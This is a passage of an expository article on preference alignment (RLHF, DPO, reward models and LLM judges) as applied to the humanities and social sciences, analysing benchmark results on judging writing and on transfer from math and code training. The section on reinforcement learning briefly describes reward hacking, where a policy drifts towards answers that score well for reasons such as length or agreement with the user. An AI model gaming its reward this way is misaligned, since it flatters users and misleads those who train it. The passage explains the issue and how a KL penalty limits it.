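# Preference alignment for the humanities and social sciences, and the data it requires

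## Preference alignment and the humanities and social sciences

Preference alignment is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. A person or a program marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. Developers apply preference alignment after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and usually after instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate sample answers to requests. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

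The humanities and social sciences (HSS) range from literature, history and philosophy to law, politics, economics and psychology. Much of the work in these fields can't be checked against a correct answer. Two essays on the same question can both be free of error while one is plainly better, or while competent readers disagree about which is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. Readers can say which poem they prefer, and perhaps why, but they can't look up which is better the way they could look up whether a model has correctly named the president of the United States.

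### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Many interfaces offer a scale from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better", and Anthropic's early work used eight steps with no tie. Before training, though, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. Meta tried to use the strength in Llama 2 by requiring a larger difference in score when annotators had judged the difference in quality to be larger. It dropped this method in Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, the gains had shrunk with scale.

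The "chosen" answer is the one preferred over the other in its pair, and it is not necessarily correct. Both answers may be wrong, or both right, in which case the label shows only that one was clearer, safer or less mistaken.

To learn from such labels a developer needs a rule that ties them to a quantity. The usual rule comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer to a given prompt has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

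$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for judges who disagree, but it treats their disagreement as noise around a real difference in score.

Only differences between rewards count, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the example of an answer that scores −14.5, a number one can compare only with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The rewards also lie on a single line. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, and judges should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real readers can break that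 rule, for example by preferring A to B for its evidence, B to C for its prose, and C to A for its originality.

### From reward model to reinforcement learning

Nobody observes the rewards directly. A reward model estimates them from the pairs. Developers usually build one out of an existing language model by adding a small layer that takes the model's internal state at the end of an answer and outputs one number. They then adjust the whole until the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, that amounts to minimising

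$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

A reward model's loss on a pair of answers is 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below it.

The fitted reward model then stands in for the annotators. During reinforcement learning the language model (the "policy", in the jargon) writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy's probabilities towards the answers that scored well. Without a restraint this goes wrong, since the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the annotators compared. The policy can drift towards answers that score well for a bad reason, such as their length or their agreement with the user's stated opinion. Researchers call this reward hacking. To limit it, the objective subtracts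 a penalty for distance from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of straying.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers don't need the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution to the penalised objective above. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it was in the reference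 model.

The same formula also runs backwards, from probabilities to rewards:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share it, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in which the language model itself is the only unknown:

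$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $x$, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The logarithm is natural, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient from the penalised objective.

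*BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for preference training in HSS. Suppose that partway through training with this value, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the chosen answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is 0.574, so the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. At the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The pair has therefore moved in the right direction, though not far. The strength of the next update depends on $\sigma(-0.3)$, which is about 0.43. If the two log-ratios were swapped, this value would be about 0.57, because the loss gives more weight to pairs that the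 model has in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising, and answering in single-turn dialogue. None of those tasks is much like scholarly argument. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's rapid spread to the resource demands and instability of the older two-stage method. DPO simplifies training, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which places responses on a single reward scale.

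### Reward models, LLM judges and verifiable rewards

Human annotators are too slow to score every answer a model writes in training, so software scores them. The kinds of software differ in ways that matter for the humanities and social sciences.

The scalar reward models described above output one number per answer, with no written reasoning. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict, so a person can read the stated reasons. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer has prompted to compare or score answers, without training it for that task. Lambert treats generative reward modelling and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for the same thing, whereas Wang and colleagues compare several generative models trained specifically as reward models. One reason to keep the terms separate is that a generative reward model may have learned from examples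 of judgement in the field at hand, while an LLM judge has only its prompt and general ability. The order in which two answers appear can sway either kind of model, so Wang and colleagues gave a generative model credit on their benchmark only if it picked the right answer in both orders.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, in which a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs code against a set of tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common version that adds two terms, one for a correct result and one for the required format. It also describes LLM judges whose prompts contain the scoring criteria, the question and, where one exists, the correct answer. A judge's score is an opinion unless the prompt includes the correct answer, in which case the judge works much like a verifier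 but tolerates more variation in wording.

Wang and colleagues contrast human feedback with verifiable rewards. Human feedback can be used for almost any request, but it is hard to interpret, and reward models fitted to it give high scores to features that few people would count as quality. Verifiers are easy to interpret and rarely accept a wrong answer, but they work for only a narrow range of tasks and reject some correct answers. For example, a verifier that expects "3 hours" may reject "180 minutes".

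Developers can also mix the two sources of signal. In mathematics, they can produce preference pairs automatically by marking a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, and then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs. The result has the form of a preference model, but it has learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the format does not guarantee that it can do more.

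### Which subjects, and which tasks

Peng and colleagues define HSS using the subject categories of QS, a firm that ranks universities. They take the disciplines under Arts and Humanities and under Social Sciences, and reduce them to 14 domains. The definition is workable, and only the domains at its edges, such as sport and healthcare, are debatable.

Classifying questions by academic department doesn't show how they can be settled, since economics includes proofs and literary history includes many dates. How a question is settled matters more for preference alignment, and on that basis work in the humanities and social sciences falls into four kinds of task: questions of fact, interpretation, evaluation or advice, and writing. One request can contain all four. For example, a student might ask a model about the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain: "When did Parliament repeal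 the Corn Laws, why did Robert Peel support repeal, was he right to split his party over it, and can you write the opening paragraph of a popular history of the episode?"

The date of the Corn Laws' repeal, 1846, is a question of fact that a program can check. But the Act lowered the duties in stages and reached a nominal rate only in 1849, so a checker that accepts only "1846" could fail a well-informed reply about when protection ended.

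Why Peel supported repeal of the Corn Laws is a matter of interpretation. Historians have pointed to the potato blight in Ireland, to his growing belief in free trade, and to his wish to calm middle-class agitation before it threatened aristocratic government. An answer that calls Peel a Whig or quotes a speech he never gave is wrong, and a checker with good sources could catch the error. The remaining answers can't be checked against a single correct one, but some use the evidence better than others.

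Whether he was right is a question of evaluation, and the answer depends partly on what a party leader owes his followers. Requests for advice also call for evaluation, such as whether a tenant should accept a settlement or a city should freeze rents. Someone can verify the facts and the law behind the advice, but two sound advisers may still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

The opening paragraph is a writing task. A program can count its words or confirm that it mentions Peel. Lambert gives a similar example, a request for a poem in which every sentence begins with the letter g. A few lines of code can check whether the poem follows that rule, but passing the check doesn't show that the poem is good.

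Of the four, only the question of fact has an answer that a program can fully check. A program can check parts of interpretation, evaluation and writing, but not most of what distinguishes good work in them.

That division separates two failings that are easily confused. A model that dates repeal to 1832 lacks knowledge of the field. Another model may know the dates, the speeches and the rival schools of historians but be unable to rank work in the field, scoring a flat list of causes above an argument that weighs them. More training text might correct the first failing without correcting the second. Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that the quality of a model's output can change with little change in its knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on their preference pairs. Its score on the humanities part of MMLU, a multiple-choice examination, barely changed,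 from 65.87 to 66.12, while its score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 58.65 to 64.00. This evidence is indirect, because the writing score measures how well the model writes, not how well it ranks work. The score also came from another language model acting as judge, and the gain on a second writing benchmark was under one point.

### Why preference pairs look suited to HSS

Here are two replies to the question about Peel's motives. Reply A reads: "Peel supported repeal because the potato blight of 1845 threatened Ireland with famine, because he had come to accept the economic case for free trade, and because the Anti-Corn Law League had made the duties hard to defend." Reply B reads: "The blight explains the timing of Peel's decision better than his reason for it. He had been cutting tariffs since 1842, and a law that kept some duty on grain until 1849 was poorly suited to relieving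 a famine in 1846."

Neither reply contains a factual error, so a verifier cannot tell them apart, but a historian can do so at once. She may mark B as chosen because it ranks the causes and gives grounds for the ranking. She does not need to write a model answer first, or even to believe that one exists. This makes preference alignment attractive for HSS, and Peng and colleagues call it "naturally suited" to these subjects because their tasks lack standard answers and depend on judgements of quality.

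The argument establishes that people can supply preference pairs in history or philosophy, but the method itself gives reasons to doubt that a model will learn good history from them. A schoolteacher might choose A because it covers the causes a pupil has to know, and the dataset would record her label in the same form as the historian's, without the reason for either. Wang and colleagues make the same point about online votes. On some Reddit forums the comment with the most votes is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct, and a model trained on the votes alone has to infer which principle the voters applied.

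Disagreement among annotators is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues observe that conventional DPO assumes that they all have the same preferences, and that this often tilts the model towards the majority. Suppose 100 historians compare the two replies and 73 choose B. Bradley-Terry fits a reward difference of about 1, whether all 100 found the choice close and leaned towards B, or 73 from one school chose B and 27 from another chose A, all without hesitation.

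## Detecting errors and judging quality: how reward models do on writing

A reward model can rank the two replies about Peel's motives only if its training taught it something besides finding mistakes. A common argument holds that it did not:

1. Most pairs in standard preference datasets set a sound answer against a flawed one.
2. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to find flaws.
3. Answers in HSS often differ in quality when neither has a flaw.
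4. A reward model therefore has little to go on when it compares them, and it often ranks them wrongly.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) made this argument about creative writing and built a benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, to test it. They concluded that current RLHF mainly teaches models to detect objective errors and does little to teach them creativity, style or emotional force. Some steps of the argument are better supported than others.

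### What the training pairs contain

Nobody in this debate gives a count of flawed answers, so the claim about the data rests on how developers assemble it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, describe a typical recent mixture of 60,000 pairs. They took 12,000 from HelpSteer3, in which annotators also explained their choices, and the other 48,000 from six collections that cover general assistance, code, mathematics, safety, instruction following and writing. In mathematics and code, the rejected answer usually fails. In safety, the model shouldn't have given it, and in instruction following, it tends to miss something the user asked for. In general assistance, it may or may not contain an error. The writing pairs come from LitBench, a collection of Reddit stories ranked by readers' votes, and a story can lose a vote without containing a mistake.

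HelpSteer3 records its annotators' reasons for their preferences. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits those reasons into single points. In its worked example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred the second of two answers and gave four reasons. The first answer left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over the limit, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. All four reasons are faults. The example may exaggerate how much the expert relied on faults, because Wang, Liu and colleagues kept concrete reasons and discarded generic subjective ones. A remark that one advertisement was livelier would probably have been discarded.

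Data made specially for writing can also be slanted toward error detection. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) presents a method for training reward models for writing that creates better and worse examples by dropping requirements from the instructions. A reward model trained on these examples learns to detect omissions, which is useful but still a kind of error detection.

So the first step of the argument holds for mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, but nobody has shown it holds for ordinary conversation.

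### What reward models learn from the pairs

The usual evidence that reward models become detectors of errors comes from comparing their scores on different benchmarks. The scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and 96.1% on its reasoning part, according to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). On the writing pairs of Ying and colleagues, it scored 46.8% in English and 51.2% in Chinese, where guessing would give 50%.

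The argument predicts such a drop, but the two benchmarks differ in length as well as in the presence of flaws. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, found that answers average about 195 tokens (words or pieces of words) in RewardBench and about 3,500 in their sample of WritingPreferenceBench. A reward model that was merely bad at judging long texts would show a similar drop.

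Comparing a model's scores on the same tests before and after training avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained two small models as generative reward models on their 60,000 pairs, rewarding them only for correct format and verdict. Qwen3-4B rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, and from 62.8% to 63.3% on LitBench. Gemma3-12B rose from 44.1% to 55.6% on RewardBench 2 but fell from 67.0% to 66.7% on LitBench. Training added at least ten points on the general benchmark but barely changed accuracy on stories, even though the training data included story pairs.

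Public reward models show the same separation. Of the six that Li and colleagues list for reference, UltraRM-13B does best on LitBench, at 69.8%, but scores only 53.1% on RewardBench 2. CE-RM-4B does nearly the reverse, scoring 57.4% on LitBench and 70.8% on RewardBench 2. The two models would not rank in opposite orders if both scores reflected one general ability to judge answers.

These results suggest that the usual pairs teach little about quality in writing. They don't establish that the pairs teach a model to find flaws, and some evidence suggests that they don't. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the Tips advertisements to two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, and both picked the same answer as the expert. o3 named three of the expert's four reasons, but o3-mini named none. o3-mini praised the second answer for its emojis and for its claim that its advertisements were under 100 characters,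 but didn't count the characters in either answer. The best of the 19 models they tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

They also found that training a generative reward model on verdicts alone made its reasons less like the human ones. When they rewarded the model only for a right verdict backed by the right reasons, it recovered 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25%. These results don't directly show what the model has learned, because its stated reasons may not be what caused its verdict. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines the internal states of reward models with six probing tasks for different dimensions of preference, and finds that the models often fail to capture several dimensions at once.

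A reward model may therefore learn only the surface signs that tend to accompany flaws and merits. Chen and colleagues describe how such signs misled Qwen3-Max when it judged an answer of about 12,000 tokens on computational chemistry. The answer covered much general background but gave only a few sentences to the user's actual problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and a human expert gave it 5.87.

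### How WritingPreferenceBench works

Ying and colleagues aimed to collect pairs of texts in which neither has errors but one is still better. Two experienced creative writing teachers drafted short blueprints for requests in 51 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded these into full requests, which the teachers reviewed and revised, typically over three to five rounds. One request is for a poem that presents a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now a storage cupboard, as the guardian of the family's memories. Another is for a biography of Frida Kahlo that explains how pain fueled her painting.

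Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the answers, those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored what was left. They had passed a test in criticising sample texts and completed eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples. Each annotator scored answers independently on this scale:

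| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Creative | original, stylish and fit to publish |
| 2 | Competent | complete and well structured, but predictable |
| 1 | Formulaic | technically correct, but written to a rigid template |
| 0 | Elementary | fundamentally flawed or off topic |

A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confounding difference, such as a large gap in length. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

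The condition on agreement is weak, because if three annotators each prefer one of two texts, at least two of them must agree. The required gap in scores excludes more pairs, and it makes the remaining ones fairly easy for a human reader to judge. In a typical English pair, the annotators thought one text was fit to publish and found the other competent or formulaic.

The 51 categories include some that are close to HSS work, such as argumentative essays, biographies, book reviews and debate scripts, and many that are not, such as product manuals, slogans, gaming fiction and internet memes. None covers historical interpretation or legal argument, and the annotators were specialists in assessing creative writing. The benchmark therefore tests the argument on writing that is related to HSS work but different from it. For history or philosophy, the claim that answers often differ without any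 being flawed rests on examples like the replies about Peel.

### What the benchmark found

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 LLM judges, all released by 2025. The table shows the share of pairs on which each reward model preferred the same text as the annotators, with three of the LLM judges for comparison.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar, for mathematics | 46.8% | 53.5% |
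| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
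| OpenAI o3 (high effort) | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The scalar reward models average 52.7% and the LLM judges 53.9%, while the best generative reward model reaches 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude from these figures that scalar reward models fail on subjective quality, and that a reward model needs to write out its reasoning before it can judge writing well. But among the LLM judges, models built to reason at length did no better than the others, and o3 did worse than chance. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the judges' lack of training on preferences.

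They also reported that a model's accuracy varies widely between genres. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. They took this variation as a sign that reward models rely on shortcuts specific to each genre.

### Checking the claims against the tables

The 81.8% figure comes from one model in one language. The six results for generative reward models average about 64.6%, and the four from the other two models average about 58%. The discussion in *Beyond Correctness* gives 62.5% as the accuracy of the top bilingual reward model. That figure matches RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, but the same table includes a stronger model.

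The top-scoring model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, also has an odd score of 85.9% for English scriptwriting. The other scores in that category fit a group of 23 pairs (22 in one case), where 5 correct answers give 21.7% and 18 give 78.3%. With 23 pairs, a model can score 82.6% or 87.0% but nothing in between, unless the figure averages several runs.

At least one scalar reward model performs better than chance. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs. The standard error of a guesser's score on that many pairs is $\sqrt{0.25/1200}$, or about 1.4 points, so the model is almost nine standard errors above chance. It also matches the better of the two other generative models in English. Ying and colleagues describe the scalar average of 52.7% as statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but an average over four models is weak evidence about any one of them.

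AceMath-7B was built to assess solutions in mathematics, so it should be the best test of whether training on right and wrong solutions produces a pure detector of errors. Its English row is unusable, however. Its scores for seven of the eight genres, its average and its standard deviation are identical to those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a model nearly four times its size from a different developer. The scores for functional documents differ by one point, 48.0% against 49.0%. Two models could hardly produce these rows independently, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The only usable score for AceMath-7B is 53.5% on the 600 Chinese pairs, which is within the range of guesswork and slightly higher than either Skywork model's score on the same pairs.

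The large differences in scores between genres are weaker evidence than they look. The Chinese poetry scores imply that the category has only about 11 pairs, so AceMath-7B's 18.2% is two correct answers out of 11. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, so one such result among dozens of scores is unsurprising. Ying and colleagues say that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but 51 categories would then need at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and the benchmark has 600.

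The small size of the groups also accounts for most of the spread in Chinese. A model with an even chance on every pair would show a standard deviation of about 10 points across the eight genres by luck alone, and the four scalar models average 10.0. In English the groups are larger and luck would produce about 7 points, but the models range from 7.3 to 12.4, so some of that variation is probably real.

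The pairs are also less closely matched for length than the benchmark's summary suggests. In English, the chosen texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. In Chinese, the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. A minority of very long texts raises the averages for the chosen side, and in English the chosen texts vary about three times as much in length as the rejected ones. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words in English and 1,341 and 1,219 in Chinese. Reward models often favour longer answers, so the mismatch should have helped the scalar models, which makes their low scores more striking. It may equally have helped RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Ying and colleagues did not test a rule that always picks the longer text, which would have shown how well a judge could score on length alone.

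Some flaws seem to have survived the filter. The full annotator guidelines label a score of 1 "Formulaic / Flawed" and apply it to texts in the wrong language or with awkward and misplaced vocabulary. The median score of the rejected Chinese texts is 1, so at least half of them scored 1 or below. This weakens the claim that the benchmark measures taste alone, but it doesn't excuse the reward models' poor results. A good error detector should have been able to use the remaining flaws to pick the better text, yet the scalar models averaged only 53% in Chinese. Perhaps they had learned to detect arithmetic errors and failures to follow instructions, but not clumsy, formulaic writing.

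### Reruns and later results

The first independent test did not reproduce the highest score. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the English pairs, 22 points below the original figure. The cause of the gap is unclear, but a general difference in method is unlikely, because their result for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is 57.4%, very close to the original 56.8%. Their rows for the two Skywork models match the original table in every cell, which suggests that they copied them, so those rows are not independent confirmation.

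If 59.8% is right, the generative results average about 61%, not 64.6%, and the best reward model in the original English table is RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model. The highest score Xu and colleagues report is 63.2%, for their own model, which lists criteria before it judges.

Other tests disagree about whether generative reward models have any advantage on writing. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a generative model trained on stories agrees with expert annotators 68.3% of the time, against 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model. But in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, a scalar model from the Skywork series scores 67.7% on writing tasks and a generative verifier 62.4%. The verifier does better on reasoning tasks than on writing, while the scalar model does slightly worse on reasoning. *RMGAP* suggests that differences in format and phrasing may distract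 generative models when texts are long. These studies differ in training data and type of text as well as model design, so none of them isolates the effect of written reasoning.

Newer models have brought little improvement in LLM judges. Chen and colleagues gave 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench to seven models, one of them in two modes, and presented each pair in both orders. With a plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 63.9% for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The average was 57.7%, and adding written criteria to the prompt changed it by about 0.1 percentage points.

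Some of these low scores come from judges whose preferences change with the order of the texts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its preference on 62% of the pairs when the two texts were swapped. A reversed pair counts as half correct when accuracy is averaged over both orders, so the published figures imply that the model was right on about 72% of the pairs it judged consistently. Kimi-K2.6 reversed its preference on only 10.6% of pairs, but by the same calculation it was right on just 57% of the rest. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding the reversals would considerably improve the labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though it would remove most of the data, and would bring almost no improvement to those from Kimi-K2.6.

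Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the contrast between finding errors and judging quality. In one task, the same judges had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the correct answer. With a plain prompt they averaged 54.9%, lower than on the writing pairs, though the two formats are not strictly comparable. When the prompt included a reference answer, the average rose to 81.7%. Much of the apparent skill at detecting errors may depend on having a correct answer to compare against, which the writing tasks don't have.

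*Not X, but When* (2026) is a narrower test that includes judges from autumn 2026. It examines the habit, in language models writing in Mandarin, of using "not X but Y" to correct a claim nobody had made. The judges compared answers containing such a correction with versions that made only the positive statement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred to keep unwarranted corrections in 63% of comparisons, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 52%. Both versions are grammatical, and a verifier would pass either. Sonnet therefore leans towards a mannerism that careful readers find tiresome, while Sol is almost indifferent to it. A single mannerism is weak evidence of a model's judgement in general, but this is the kind of difference that reward models are said to miss.

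The strongest recent reward models do somewhat better than the untrained judges. Li and colleagues trained a generative reward model using human critiques, with a second model checking whether its assessments covered the points a human critic would raise. Built on Gemma3-12B, it scored 69.6% on LitBench and 65.2% on WQ-Arena, another test of writing quality. The best of the six public models they list scored 69.8% and 59.2%. Training with critiques raised scores by about three points on each test compared with ordinary training on verdicts, which supports the idea that a label alone omits much of what an annotator knows. On published tests up to October 2026, most reward models and judges agree with human readers on between 50% and 70% of writing pairs. Training on the same kind of text can raise the figure, as later work on story reward models shows. Because readers disagree among themselves,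 the highest attainable score is below 100%.

Developers want a reward that makes a model write better, and accuracy on fixed pairs is only a proxy for that. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before their verdict with judges that give the verdict directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of creative writing. But when the judges supplied the preferences for online DPO, in which a model trains on comparisons of its own fresh answers, the direct judges produced the models rated as better writers. This result has a serious limitation. The ratings came from another language model, fine-tuned on Reddit votes, which also gave its verdicts without reasoning and belonged to the same family as the judges. It may have favoured models trained by judges like itself.

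## Whether training on mathematics and code carries over

A developer can train a language model on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards instead of preference data. Models trained this way have made large gains in competition mathematics and programming. If those gains extended to law or history, the humanities and social sciences might need few preference pairs of their own.

Researchers call this effect transfer and measure it as the change in a model's score on a kind of task not included in the training. Transfer is positive if the score rises and negative if it falls.

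Training on mathematics and code might improve a model's reasoning in the humanities and social sciences without improving its taste. Practice on proofs could help it spot a weak step in an argument about Peel's motives, but it is less obvious how that practice would help it write a good opening paragraph about him. Tests with set answers can detect whether reasoning has transferred, but readers have to judge whether taste has.

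### Transfer to law, finance and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions their reinforcement learning started from. Fourteen had trained on mathematics, code or both, two on finance, one on instruction following and one on chat. The paper used four benchmarks in mathematics, seven in code, and five in what it calls knowledge-intensive reasoning. Those five cover medicine (PubMedQA and MedQA), checking statements against tables (TabFact), law (LegalBench) and finance (FinBench).

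On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on subjects in a model's training data and fell by 3.19 points on other subjects. Hu and colleagues also calculated odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct answer after training by the odds before, so a value below 1 means a decline. For example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% takes the odds from 1 to 1.5, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5. The average odds ratio was 3.10 on subjects in the training data and 1.32 on other subjects.

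Two coding models from the Absolute Zero series dominate the averages, which explains why an average odds ratio is above 1 despite a fall in accuracy. Their starting versions scored only 0.5% and 5.0% on MBPP, a set of easy programming problems, probably because they failed to answer in the expected format. Without these two models, the odds ratios average 1.11 and 0.93, and the average gain in accuracy on familiar subjects disappears.

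For HSS, the useful comparison is limited to models trained on mathematics, code or both. These models gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tests, which is close to zero transfer. Of the 14 models, eight improved on LegalBench and six declined, with a median change of less than 0.2 points. Scores on FinBench were less stable, with seven models improving, seven declining, and six moving by more than ten points.

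These models differ in their training methods as well as their data, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from one domain, with the same algorithm and settings. The table gives accuracy on the five knowledge-intensive tests.

| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge questions |
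|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| MedQA | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| TabFact | 66.8% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| LegalBench | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains from training on mathematics and code don't carry over to domains with a different style of reasoning, where they report statistically significant losses. The losses come mostly from FinBench, with a smaller contribution from MedQA. The law score hardly changed in any of the runs.

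The last column doesn't fit their explanation well. The copy trained on knowledge questions also scored lower on knowledge-intensive tests, and it did worst of all on FinBench. Its reward, which it earned only when its answer matched a stored string, had risen by 71% during training, so it had learned to answer its training questions. Mathematics and code may have been poor preparation for finance, but a broad mixture of non-technical questions was too.

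By contrast, when Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the mathematics problems in another run, its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its LegalBench score again barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.5%.

### Measuring the distance between kinds of reasoning

To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues tried to measure how similar reasoning is across domains. They sampled up to 100 tasks from each benchmark, 1,470 in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through them. GPT-4o then labelled each step of the written reasoning as one of eight types, such as restating the question, planning, carrying out an operation, weighing alternative cases or verifying a result. Each domain's profile was the share of its steps that belonged to each type.

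They compared the profiles with the Jeffreys divergence. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of step type $i$ in two domains, it is

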